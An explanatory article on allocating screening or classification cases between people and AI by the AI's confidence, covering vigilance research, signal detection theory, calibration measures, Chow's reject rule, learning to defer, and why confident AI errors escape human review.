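# Dividing work between people and AI by model uncertainty, and its effect on human vigilance

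## What are adaptive and adaptable allocation, and what is vigilance?

Function allocation is the division of tasks or cases between a person and a machine. Designers of cockpits, power stations and chemical plants have argued about it since the middle of the twentieth century, and it arises again wherever an artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of a job that a trained person used to do alone. The division affects how accurate the combined work is, how much of it the person does, and how attentive the person stays over hours of work.

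In the English breast screening programme, for example, two specialists separately examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. A trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes readers working through batches of 30 to 50 women, typically without a break, at about two women a minute. The work is highly skilled and pressurised, but repetitive and often not intellectually hard. Suppose a clinic adds an AI to work alongside one of these readers.

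In static allocation, the division of work stays fixed during operation. The clinic could decide in advance, for example, that a person reads every first-time scan and the AI reads every repeat scan. In adaptive allocation, the system changes the division during operation according to a rule. The AI might keep the scans it is confident about and pass the others to the person. In adaptable allocation, the user changes the division during operation. The person might turn the AI on when the queue is long and off for scans that need a human reader.

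In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) distinguish static from dynamic allocation by when tasks are assigned. Designers set a static allocation while designing the system, whereas a dynamic allocation lets tasks be reassigned during use. Adaptive and adaptable allocation are both dynamic, and both require coordination at every handover. An adaptable system also needs the operator's time and attention to start any change, and a busy operator may have neither to spare.

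Researchers define these terms differently. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues use Scerbo's definition, under which a system is truly adaptive only if both the user and the system can start a change. The scan AI that refers cases by its own rule and gives the reader no say would not count as adaptive. Feigh and colleagues distinguish adaptive from adaptable systems more simply, by whether a human controls the change. A system that switches by itself but has an override button is therefore adaptive under Scerbo's definition and a mixture under the simpler one, so two studies of "adaptive" automation may disagree because they mean different things by the term.

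### What makes an adaptive system switch

Every adaptive system needs a trigger, the measurement or event that makes it shift work. Bailey and colleagues go through the main candidates in the human-factors literature:

- Critical events. The system switches when something that the designers specified in advance happens. Feigh and colleagues give the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that takes over the flying when a crash is imminent. Such a trigger fits easily into established procedures, but it is insensitive to how the operator is doing.
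- Operator performance. The system treats a departure from expected performance as a sign of high workload and reallocates tasks. Critics object that this needs an enormous database of how operators perform.
- Models of the operator. The system combines its own current state, outside events and past behaviour into a prediction of what the person will do, and switches on the strength of that prediction.
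- Operator physiology. Pupil size, heart rate variability or brain waves stand in for the person's mental state. Bailey and colleagues computed an "engagement index" from electrodes on the scalp: 20 × beta / (alpha + theta), where each Greek letter is the power in one band of brain-wave frequencies. They updated it every two seconds over a sliding 20-second window. The attraction is that a person watching a screen may do almost nothing visible for long stretches, and the signal keeps coming anyway.

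Designers can also combine these triggers. Uncertainty-based allocation is adaptive allocation with a different trigger, the AI's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Feigh and colleagues sort triggers into five families (operator, system, environment, task or mission, and time or place), and machine uncertainty fits best among the system-based ones. They also describe an early naval system for classifying targets that changes mode when it has difficulty identifying one. The automation handles the routine classifications, leaving the operator free for the difficult ones.

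The scan AI works the same way. Handing a case from the AI to the person is called a referral, or deferral in machine-learning papers. The reader gets the referred cases, and the AI decides the ones it retains. Coverage is the share of cases the AI retains, so an AI that retains 700 of 1,000 scans has a coverage of 70 percent. This division of work depends on how well the AI estimates its own uncertainty, and so on its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated AI states 95 percent confidence, it is right on about 95 in 100 such scans. The other five or so are confident errors, wrong decisions made with high confidence, and they won't be referred to the reader if the rule retains scans at that confidence level.

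Uncertainty also differs from the older triggers (performance, physiology and operator models) because they are meant to track the person, while it depends on the case and the machine. This matters for attention because a fresh reader at nine in the morning and an exhausted one at four in the afternoon would receive the same referrals.

Experimenters use yoked control to separate the effect of a trigger from the effect of switching itself. A yoked participant receives another participant's schedule of switches without influencing it. For example, Bailey and colleagues had 40 students do a set of flight-like tasks, one of which alternated between manual and automatic. Half the students triggered the switches with their own brain signals, while the others received the same pattern of switches from a partner's session.

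### Mackworth's clock

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare, unpredictable signals over a long period. Research on it began with radar operators. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace it to a 1944 Royal Air Force report in which operators' detection of submarines and aircraft dropped after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and published his best-known results in 1948.

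Shalev describes the design in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer travel round a blank white face, moving the same distance every second. They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break.

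After the first 30 minutes people missed markedly more skips, and this continued until the watch ended. The break restored performance completely. Mackworth also tried two variations on the two-hour watch. In one, participants also had to listen for a telephone, which made them worse overall. But detection rose sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, where participants knew to expect more signals, but this made no difference to their performance.

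The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or rise in response time, as a watch goes on. Hundreds of laboratory studies have reproduced it, but they have not established exactly what declines.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate the different reasons an observer might miss more signals. It treats each look at a scan or a clock as producing some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Signals produce more evidence on average than noise, but the two distributions overlap, so some healthy scans look worse than some cancerous ones. The observer reports a signal when the evidence passes a cutoff, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the observer tells signals from noise, and it falls as the overlap grows.

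Take an imaginary reader who sees 100 scans with a tumour and 100 without.

| State of the reader | Hits (tumours reported) | False alarms (healthy scans reported) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, more cautious | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, less able to tell | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both later readers miss 31 tumours, so only their false alarms distinguish them. The cautious reader sees as well as before but has become reluctant to report, while the other has got worse at the task. The usual formulas are d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

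*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, reviews why people usually detect fewer signals over time. In sensory tasks, most of the drop seems to come from observers adopting a more cautious criterion for reporting a signal, presumably because they learn how rare signals are. Losses of sensitivity are more selective and tend to appear when events come fast and each takes a lot of processing. Gyles and colleagues also consider lapses, which the standard theory leaves out. During a lapse, the observer briefly stops attending, and any response is a guess unrelated to the stimulus. Lapses distort d′, the measure of sensitivity, so some of the sensitivity losses in older studies may not be real.

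### Why attention falls

According to one explanation, resource depletion theory, vigilance is hard mental work that drains a limited capacity, and detection falls as that capacity runs down. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) point out in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that this fits badly with how quickly the decrement can set in and how quickly a short break can reverse it.

The rival family of theories attributes the vigilance decrement to underload. The mindlessness account holds that responding to a monotonous task becomes a habit and people zone out, but it has trouble explaining decrements in complex, absorbing work. Resource-control theory, a later version, holds that capacity stays constant but people lose control over it, so more and more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. Mackworth's telephone message seems easier to reconcile with this theory than with depletion, because an appeal to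 try harder cannot restore depleted capacity. However, it might persuade someone to use what capacity remains, so the result is only suggestive.

These theories predict different effects of allocation. If watching drains people, a machine that takes over part of the work should preserve their attention for the remaining cases. If people drift because too little is happening, the same machine could make them drift more by leaving longer gaps with nothing to do.

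Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, questions the framing that both camps share. He proposes that the classic curve shows growing "invigilance" in people who are made to monitor, rather than a loss of capacity. On this view, the fault lies with work that forces people to stare at a display on which hardly anything happens. Hancock suggests more generally that modern technical environments may create new psychological phenomena, which he calls "iatrogenic", a medical word that describes an illness caused by treatment.

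### How large is the decrement?

Sharpe and Tyndall take the most pessimistic view, arguing that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. They point out that attention fluctuates several times a second, brain networks for rest compete with those for tasks, and even elite soldiers and experienced meditators lapse under close study. Their occupational examples include lifeguards, who become worse at detecting drowning within ten minutes of continuous watching. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review that found vigilance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes across military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. Effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, were often above 0.70, which they interpret as the share of performance variance due to time on task. That interpretation is too strong, because partial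 eta squared leaves out variance from other sources. They accept that task structure, experience and feedback affect how much vigilance declines.

It seems that nobody attends perfectly, but if momentary lapses are equally common throughout a shift, there is no vigilance decrement. Only measurements over time can show whether people get steadily worse, and two recent sets of measurements are much more encouraging.

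Gyles and colleagues gave an online task to 200 people and analysed data from 180 of them. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, participants saw a new column of four three-digit numbers, presented as a snapshot of computer network activity. They used the average to judge whether the activity was normal (numbers scattered around 490) or malicious (around 510). One snapshot in five was malicious. In the model, people compare an error-prone estimate of the average with a cutoff when they are attentive, and guess during lapses.

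The detection rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, a change too small to distinguish from none. According to the model, the cutoff did not move, but lapses rose from about 5 to 7 percent of trials, and people who lapsed became less likely to guess "malicious". People's estimates of the average also grew more precise, which partly offset these changes.

Twelve minutes is short compared with Mackworth's two hours, and a signal rate of 20 percent is high. But the same laboratory had found clear decrements in a sensory task with the same signal rate, so these features cannot be the whole explanation. A bigger concern is that Gyles and colleagues excluded 20 people whose sensitivity was very low in any block, including the last, which could have removed some of those who deteriorated most.

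The study of mammogram readers is a stronger test because they were doing their real jobs. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the decisions of 360 expert readers on images from more than a million women in the CO-OPS trial. About one woman in a hundred had cancer, which made cancers roughly as rare as the skips on Mackworth's clock. Yet readers found cancers at a steady rate over as many as 200 women in a row, which took most readers more than two hours. Recalls for further tests fell from 4.66 percent of women at the start of a session to 3.24 percent at the 200th, mostly because readers recalled fewer healthy women. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

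In half of the trial, the two readers worked through each batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same pattern, so easier cases at the end of the list cannot explain it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers raised their criterion for recall while their sensitivity stayed the same. These readers had been recalling even women with minimal signs, so they missed few additional cancers with a stricter criterion. A Norwegian screening study of 610,104 women found a similar shift. Over the first 100 cases, false recalls fell by 19 percent and detected cancers by only 5 percent.

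Rare signals, then, do not by themselves produce a large decrement. A scan stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, whereas the skipped step that Mackworth's observers watched for was gone in a second. The readers also chose their own pace and breaks, and had reason to care about the result. This fits Hancock's argument fairly well. But the readers had to examine every scan and enter a decision on it, rather than watch a machine do the reading.

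### Telling disengagement from reduced vigilance

A supervisor who responds slowly may have become drowsy over a long session, or may have stopped paying attention because nothing has happened for the last minute. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tracked people's eyes to try to tell these two causes apart. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. They had to spot each significant change in altitude, speed, heading or flap position and judge whether the autopilot had followed a rule. The gap between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The long gaps were meant to cause disengagement, and the length of the session was meant to reduce vigilance.

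Ficarella and colleagues examined the four seconds before each change, when the display showed only background noise. After long gaps, people made fewer saccades (quick eye movements between points) and fewer but longer fixations, and they then responded more slowly. As the session went on, by contrast, they blinked more often and for longer, and their fixations became shorter. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, though that result became uncertain once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

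The slowing was linked to the gaps rather than to time spent in the session. Accuracy held at about 90 percent and responses got no slower over the 90 minutes, even though the blinks pointed to falling alertness. "Reduced vigilance" in this study therefore refers to a bodily sign, without any measured loss of detection. The sample is also very small, and a classifier that used the eye data to predict slow and fast responses was right at best 56 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, which makes it nearly useless as a practical alarm. The distinction between gaps and session time is still valuable, because a person who waits for an AI to refer something faces similar gaps, and their length depends on the allocation rule.

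### Two demands on attention

Uncertainty-based referral makes two demands on the reader's attention. The first is to judge the referred cases well. These arrive one after another, already marked as doubtful, and each needs a decision. The second applies if the reader is also answerable for the AI's work, and it is to notice errors in the cases the AI retained. The AI was confident in those cases, so nothing warns the reader of the errors. If the AI retains 700 scans and gets seven wrong, the reader has to catch one bad decision in a hundred, at unpredictable moments, which is the same kind of task as Mackworth's clock. A reader could judge all 300 referred scans correctly and still miss all seven errors, so good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on the other.

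If a clinic decides that the reader has no duty towards retained cases, the second demand disappears and no one sees the confident errors. Feigh and colleagues observe that automation often separates the assignment of a task from responsibility for its outcome, which creates new work, especially monitoring. Sharpe and colleagues similarly complain that AI tools in radiology turn active detection into passive oversight and exception handling.

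In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described both difficulties long before such tools existed. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators. She argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Skills fade without use, and an operator who has not been running the process lacks a feel for its current state. She noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel. Human-factors researchers now call this situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of a system and what it will probably do next. A scan reader who sees only doubtful images might similarly lose the sense of what ordinary ones look like.

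Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, held that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails. In uncertainty-based allocation, the AI's uncertainty serves as the alarm, which fails when the AI is confident but wrong. Bainbridge did not think that making operators keep a log would help, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also expected people to monitor badly once a system had run acceptably for a long time. This was later called complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants, and experimenters have since studied it at length.

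Adaptable allocation does not remove either demand, since a reader who switches the AI on still has to worry about its decisions, but it does let people take the work back. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

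## How does an AI use its own uncertainty to decide what to hand over?

An AI that uses its uncertainty to decide which cases to hand to a person needs a confidence score for each case, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely its answer is to be right. Raw scores are often too high or too low, so designers correct them using past cases with known answers. The AI keeps a new case if its corrected score reaches a threshold the designers chose, and otherwise hands it to a person.

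Suppose the screening clinic sets its threshold at 0.80. One scan gets a raw score of 0.93, but the AI was right on only 78 percent of past scans with similar scores. Its corrected confidence is therefore 0.78, and the scan goes to the reader. Another scan gets a raw score of 0.98. The AI was right on 91 percent of past scans with scores near that, so its corrected confidence is 0.91 and it decides the scan alone.

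### Where the score comes from

An image classifier computes one raw number for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of answer k is exp(g_k) / Σ exp(g_j), where g_k is its raw number and the sum runs over all the answers. If a scan gets a raw 2 for "cancer" and 0 for "no cancer", the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and the AI reports cancer with a confidence of 0.88. These shares, called class probabilities, require no extra computation because every prediction produces them. How often the AI is right on such scans depends on its training, and may not be 88 percent.

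Designers can instead train several models on the same task and measure how much they disagree. If eight of ten models predict cancer, the confidence might be 0.8. This works best when the training data leave the answer open, because the models then tend to give different answers. It fails when the models make the same mistake. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave 41 questions about financial documents to flagship models from six companies. Of the questions that at least one model failed, 47 percent were failed by four or more. That share fell to 14 percent under a provisional regrading that accepted correct answers in formats the original grader had missed, but the models' failures still tended to coincide. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they failed independently.

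Conformal prediction turns scores like these into a set of plausible answers. The designers take past cases with known answers and note how much probability the AI gave to the true answer in each. They then find the level that 90 percent of these cases reach, say 0.30. For a new case, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the set will contain the true answer about 90 percent of the time, even if the probabilities themselves are badly calibrated. (The exact procedure adds a small correction for the number of past cases.)

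If the AI gives the two possible answers for a scan shares of 0.95 and 0.05, its set contains only one answer, and it can act on that answer. If the shares are 0.60 and 0.40, both answers stay in the set, and the AI refers the scan to a person. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of 50 works (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), describes conformal prediction as a calibrated trigger for requests for human help from robots that run on language models. For example, a robot told to fetch "the cup" might find two cups on the table, keep both in its set, and ask which one the person meant.

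Conformal guarantees can mislead because they are averages over all cases, including those the AI hands over. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a system releases a wrong answer from the error rate among the answers it releases. If an AI decides 200 of 1,000 scans, hands over the rest and gets 50 of its decisions wrong, the first figure is 5 percent and the second is 25 percent.

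Language models write free text, so they have no short list of answers with a probability for each. A developer can use the probabilities of individual words or word fragments, but companies often withhold these from users of their commercial models. A developer can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the model gives the same answer, but this misses any error that the model repeats every time. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes less computation.

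A model's confidence before it reasons about a question is an estimate of its chance of solving it, while its confidence afterwards is an estimate of whether its particular answer is right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give both estimates and matched each to its own target. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut calibration error by 52.5 percent compared with the best method that asked for confidence only once. Stated confidence may also track a model's commitment to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), although models' decisions to abstain did partly separate right answers from wrong ones.

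### Checking and correcting the score

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes calibration, a property of a model's confidence scores, from calibration methods, which are procedures for improving it. A typical method uses held-out data, cases not used in training, to learn a function that converts raw scores into corrected ones. Training cases are unsuitable because a model can fit them almost perfectly, so its confidence on them reveals little about new cases.

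Researchers usually measure calibration in one of two ways. To compute expected calibration error, they sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and average the gaps between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 percent confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average.

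To be useful for referral, an AI's confidence scores must separate right answers from wrong ones as well as being well calibrated. An AI that is right on 80 percent of scans and gives every scan a confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but the clinic can't use those scores to choose which scans to refer. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most calibration methods adjust the scores without changing the order of the cases, so they don't change AUROC. They can lower an inflated confidence of 98 percent to 82, but they can't separate right answers from wrong ones if both get the same scores.

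When the confidence score is good, raising the threshold means the model handles fewer cases, but more accurately. *GLiDE* (2026) reports on a fast decision model that learned from slower reasoning models and uses its plain softmax output as its confidence score. In one test sample, 81.5 percent of all its answers were right. Its confidence was above 0.9 for 56 percent of the answers, and 97.4 percent of those were right, which implies about 61 percent for the rest. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore hand over 44 of every 100 answers to a person, including about 17 of the 18.5 errors, and leave one or two errors with the model.

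A clinic that wants a fixed limit on errors among the cases its AI keeps can set the threshold from past data. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each possible threshold on a calibration set, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. This keeps the error rate among accepted answers within the target with high probability, but it does not account for how well people handle the rest.

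### How well calibrated are current models?

Two years ago, language models judged their own uncertainty very badly, at least on hard questions. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert questions, models initially had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10 percent. In April 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues) reported much lower errors in those two models than in their predecessors. Among the ten most accurate models on the current leaderboard, the nine with a published figure have much lower errors, of 20 to 57 points, but even a 20-point error would make most thresholds for handing over work unreliable. The test is about as unfavourable to models as possible, though, because its makers selected questions that leading models had failed.

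Results on other tasks are often better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing and honestly reporting the chance of being right. Larger models within a generation did better than smaller ones, but newer models did not always do well, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

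Two studies from autumn 2026 allow a direct comparison of models' stated confidence with their accuracy. Sánchez asked models to state their confidence in every answer about the financial documents. *EarthRecord* (2026) did the same for questions about land changes seen from satellites. Models could answer some of these questions by computing from recorded variables, but had to read a map for others.

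| Model | Task | Mean stated confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Financial documents, only relevant files | 98 | 83 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial documents, only relevant files | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Satellite, computed | 88 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Satellite, map | 82 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Satellite, computed | 71 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Satellite, map | 63 | 79 |
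| Gemini 3 Flash | Satellite, computed | 94 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Satellite, map | 91 | 66 |

GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers in this condition a confidence of 90 or more, so a threshold of 90 percent would have referred nothing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident and would have referred cases they had right, which wastes people's effort but is safer. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, was nearly calibrated on the computed questions but badly overconfident on the maps.

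*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether texts contained unsupported claims, and found that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. Two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 points on average. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models guess an author's age group from a text. The correlation between stated confidence and being right was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12) and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), and the study could detect none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using stated confidence to decide which cases to refer would have been of little or no use on this task, and for Gemini slightly worse than picking cases at random.

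The best current models seem able to support uncertainty-based referral on some tasks, but a model's name or its results elsewhere aren't enough to assume this. A clinic would have to check the model's confidence scores on the clinic's own scans, especially the highest scores, because the AI will keep those cases instead of referring them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found three models with similar average calibration errors on proof tasks, between 0.12 and 0.13. At the highest of five confidence levels, however, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

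### Chow's rule

A confidence threshold of 0.80 or 0.90 is arbitrary until someone compares the AI with the person who would receive the case. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the basic trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. In his version, declining carries a fixed penalty c, and the best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least 1 − c. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the rule that includes the person.

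The derivation is short. Take one case, and count each error as a cost of 1. If the AI retains the case, the expected cost is the AI's chance of error, e_AI. If it refers the case, the expected cost is the person's chance of error, e_H, plus the cost of the review, c. Referral is the cheaper choice when

e_AI > e_H + c.

The total loss is the sum of the losses from all the cases, and each decision affects only the loss from its own case. Choosing the option with the lower loss in every case therefore gives the lowest possible total.

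Suppose a reader is right on 85 percent of cases, so e_H is 0.15. If the clinic would accept one more error to avoid 20 reviews, each review counts as 0.05 of an error. Referring a case then counts as 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 of an error, so the AI should refer whenever its confidence is below 0.80.

| AI confidence | AI's chance of error | Cost of referral | Decision | Resulting chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
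| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 | Retain | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Retain | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Retain | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Refer | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Refer | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.91 | | | 0.46 |

Under the rule, the AI hands the last two cases to the reader, and expected errors fall from 0.91 to 0.46. The reader alone would make an expected 0.75 errors on the five cases, so the two together do better than either alone. Adding 0.10 for the two reviews brings the total loss to 0.56, compared with 0.91 for the AI alone and 1.00 for a reader who reviews everything.

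An AI doesn't always need an exact confidence to decide what to hand over. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. With a threshold of 0.80, a true confidence of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. GPT-5.6-sol's inflated 98 percent would do no harm on average at this threshold, because its real accuracy of 83 percent is still above 80. At a threshold of 0.90, the same inflation would make the AI keep a whole batch of answers that people ought to see. Errors in confidence are most dangerous near the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were far off.

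The simple version also treats all errors alike, which no screening clinic would do. Suppose that missing a cancer is as bad as 20 false recalls, and that the AI gives a scan a 3 percent chance of cancer. The AI is 97 percent confident that the woman is healthy, so under the rule above it keeps the scan. But if a false recall counts as a loss of 1, clearing her has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.60. A reader who is right on 85 percent of both cancers and healthy scans has an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.15 × 20 + 0.97 × 0.15, or about 0.24. The review adds 0.05, bringing the total to about 0.29, so the AI should refer the scan. Soen and colleagues' version allows for this by comparing expected losses of any kind, rather than only chances of error.

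### Learning to defer

Chow's rule needs the person's chance of error, and the example used one figure for every case, but people are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer to account for this. They imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, a kind of skin cancer, and has high uncertainty about them. A plain uncertainty threshold would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting these melanomas, the model should diagnose those patients itself despite its uncertainty, and refer more of the illnesses that the doctor knows well.

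Learning to defer trains two functions. The classifier h gives an answer for each case x, and the rejector r decides who answers, with r(x) = 0 for the AI and r(x) = 1 for the person. The training data contain the true answer y and also the person's answer m. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

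Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is the whole team's error rate. A retained case adds 1 if the AI gets it wrong, and a referred case adds 1 if the person does. A designer who wants to penalize reviews adds c to the second term.

The best possible rejector refers a case when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right. With a review cost, this is Chow's rule with a separate e_H for each case. A plain threshold uses only the AI's confidence, so it treats two cases with a confidence of 0.70 alike, whereas learning to defer can refer one and keep the other. Learning to defer can also change the classifier itself, which a threshold cannot do. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model too simple to fit two groups of patients at once, and an expert who is reliable on one of them. The model does badly on both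 groups when trained alone, but training it with the expert's answers can let it leave the expert's group to the expert and fit the other group well.

Training cannot minimise this loss directly, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no hint about which small change to the model would help. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth one. They treat "refer" as one more possible answer, with its own share in the softmax, and use

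−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_refer,

where p_y is the share of the true answer and p_refer the share of referral. The first term raises the share of the true answer. The second raises the share of referral, but only on cases that the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the minimum of this loss gives the same decisions as the best rejector.

When the training loss is at its minimum, each answer's share is its true probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the person's chance of being right, and the share of referral is q / (1 + q). The AI chooses the option with the largest share. If its confidence is 0.70 and q is 0.85, the two answers get shares of 0.38 and 0.16 and referral gets 0.46, so the AI refers the case to the person. If its confidence is 0.90, the top answer gets 0.49, which is more than referral's 0.46, so the AI keeps the case.

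Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a simulated person whose answers were drawn from those of real online workers and were right 95.2 percent of the time. Together, the classifier and the person reached 96.3 percent. A rival method trained the classifier separately, estimated the person's reliability, and then compared the classifier's confidence with the person's. It reached 95.1 percent, no better than the person alone. But the first method referred about 48 percent of the images to the person, compared with 21 percent for the rival, so the results do not show what each would achieve with the same workload.

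The main practical obstacle to learning to defer is that it needs examples of people's decisions as well as true answers. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) explores how to learn from fewer examples. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Developers also often have a finished model that would be too expensive to retrain. Post-hoc methods such as Soen and colleagues' leave that model unchanged and learn only the referral rule, so they can't specialise the classifier.

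### Why confident errors get through

All these rules leave the AI with cases where it is confident but wrong, even when it is perfectly calibrated. In the five-case example, the expected number of errors in the three cases it keeps is still 0.16.

Models can also be overconfident, partly because of how they are trained. The usual training loss keeps falling as a model pushes its probabilities towards 1 on examples it already gets right, so a large model can end up almost certain about everything it has seen. Mozannar and Sontag found a version of this problem when they tested an older loss for learning to defer. The classifier's training loss went to zero while the person's stayed constant, and the system learned never to hand cases to the person. For language models, ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences also distorts a model's internal probabilities.

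An AI's confidence can be accurate on average but too high for some kinds of cases. For example, an AI might give 1,000 scans a confidence of 0.95 and get 950 of them right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But it might be right on 97 percent of 900 ordinary scans and only 77 percent of 100 scans of dense breast tissue, where tumours are harder to see. Those 100 scans would account for 23 of the 50 errors, and no confidence threshold could separate them from the rest because all 1,000 scans have the same score. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* gives a real example in which GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time on one type of unsupported claim, at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

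Other errors come from facts that the AI never receives. For example, a woman may have told the radiographer about a lump, but the AI has only her scan, which looks healthy. If 99 percent of scans like it are healthy, the AI's 99 percent confidence is correct based on the image alone, but too high for a patient with a lump. A person who can read her notes could do better, but the AI has no reason to refer the scan.

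The share of errors that escape review depends on the model and the grading. When Sánchez mixed the relevant financial documents with irrelevant ones, the six models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72 percent of their wrong answers, or about 50 percent under the provisional regrading. A threshold of 0.80 would therefore have let about half or more of the errors through without human review. The study is small, but even the lower figure is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such a threshold.

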